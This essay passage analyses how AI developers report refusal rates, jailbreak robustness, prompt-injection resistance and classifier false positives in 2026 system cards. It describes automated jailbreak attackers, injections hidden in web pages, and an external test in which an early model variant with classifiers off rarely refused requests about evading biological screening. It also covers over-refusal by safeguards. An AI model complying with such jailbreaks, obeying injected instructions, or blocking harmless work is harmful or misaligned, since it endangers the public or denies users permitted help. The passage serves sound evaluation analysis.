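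OpenAI's choice of test prompts may exaggerate the improvement, because it built the main benchmark around requests that existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of requests, independently and at random. On a test containing only the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, but choosing prompts this way also makes comparisons with older models less reliable.

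OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card's fixed jailbreak tests, automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so comparisons with those models may favor Astra. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This guards against Astra having simply learned one attacker's style, but doesn't correct for prompts that were unusually hard for earlier models.

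Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test where attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns. This result is stronger evidence of robust refusals than the fixed tests provide.

OpenAI also uses adversarial training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. An automated attacker searches for injections, and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of these attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. This differs from refusing a harmful user, because the model should normally ignore the hidden instructions and finish the user's task.

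Results on typical requests differ greatly from results on hard ones, so readers can't compare a model tested on typical traffic with another tested on hard cases. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy if people used the model as they had used GPT-5.2 Thinking, or about one violation in 2,150 responses.

Google's model cards are the hardest to place on a Pareto front because they report changes in rates without the rates themselves. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a change of 0.10 percentage points in text safety compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro, measured by automated internal tests. The same figure could describe a change from 1.0% to 1.1% or from 20.0% to 20.1%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* uses the same format.

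Anthropic has published rates for some earlier models. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The unsafe share fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. But the company's later summary of Opus 5 describes safety as comparable to Opus 4.8 and over-refusal as among the lowest of any recent model.

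### Refusals that come from outside the model

Many of the refusals users encounter come from classifiers that monitor conversations and block certain requests or answers. These classifiers can't cause forgetting because developers can adjust them without retraining the model, but they can still block harmless requests or answers.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A biologist could therefore get a refusal from Fable and an answer from Mythos without any difference in training.

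Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that after release Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The 85% refers to all biology blocks, and the fall in the false positive rate would depend on how many of the original blocks were mistaken.

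For Fable 5.1, which was more capable at cybersecurity, Anthropic again accepted more false positives to get a wider safety margin. Its safeguards were less likely to block harmless work than Fable 5's were at launch, but more likely than Opus 5's.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users whom the company's systems flag as potentially high risk. In the cutoff example, this would mean a cutoff of 0.5 for flagged users and 1.5 for everyone else. If the flags are reasonably accurate, this can give a better overall tradeoff than any single cutoff, because the flags add information that isn't in the prompt.

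Which requests a model refuses can also change a lot shortly before release. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted how both models respond to high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, describes a related problem in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant with its external classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. The updated variant refused every request in that test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers had been blocking requests that the model itself rarely refused. The test results do not show whether the updated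 variant also refused legitimate biology questions more often.

### Why these figures reveal little about replay

None of the 2026 comparisons isolate the effect of replay, which would require changing only the replay data. For Astra, OpenAI credits improvements in everything from the pretraining data to how responses were graded during reinforcement learning, and it also introduced new training techniques for robustness. Any of these changes could have reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

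Outsiders can't work out the effect from the training data either, because companies rarely disclose their mixes. OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training content, prepared under the EU's AI Act, describes private third-party data only as "spanning a diverse set of domains". A reader would need to know the share of refusals, borderline prompts and general examples at each stage of training, and preferably their shares of the answer tokens.

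Without those details, we can learn little even from a model with no measured capability loss. Its developer might have replayed a lot of general data or used reinforcement learning that caused little forgetting. The model might have lost some ability during safety training and regained it in a later stage. The best public evidence from a major developer about how the data mix affects refusal is therefore still Meta's work from 2023 and 2024, on models far less capable than today's.
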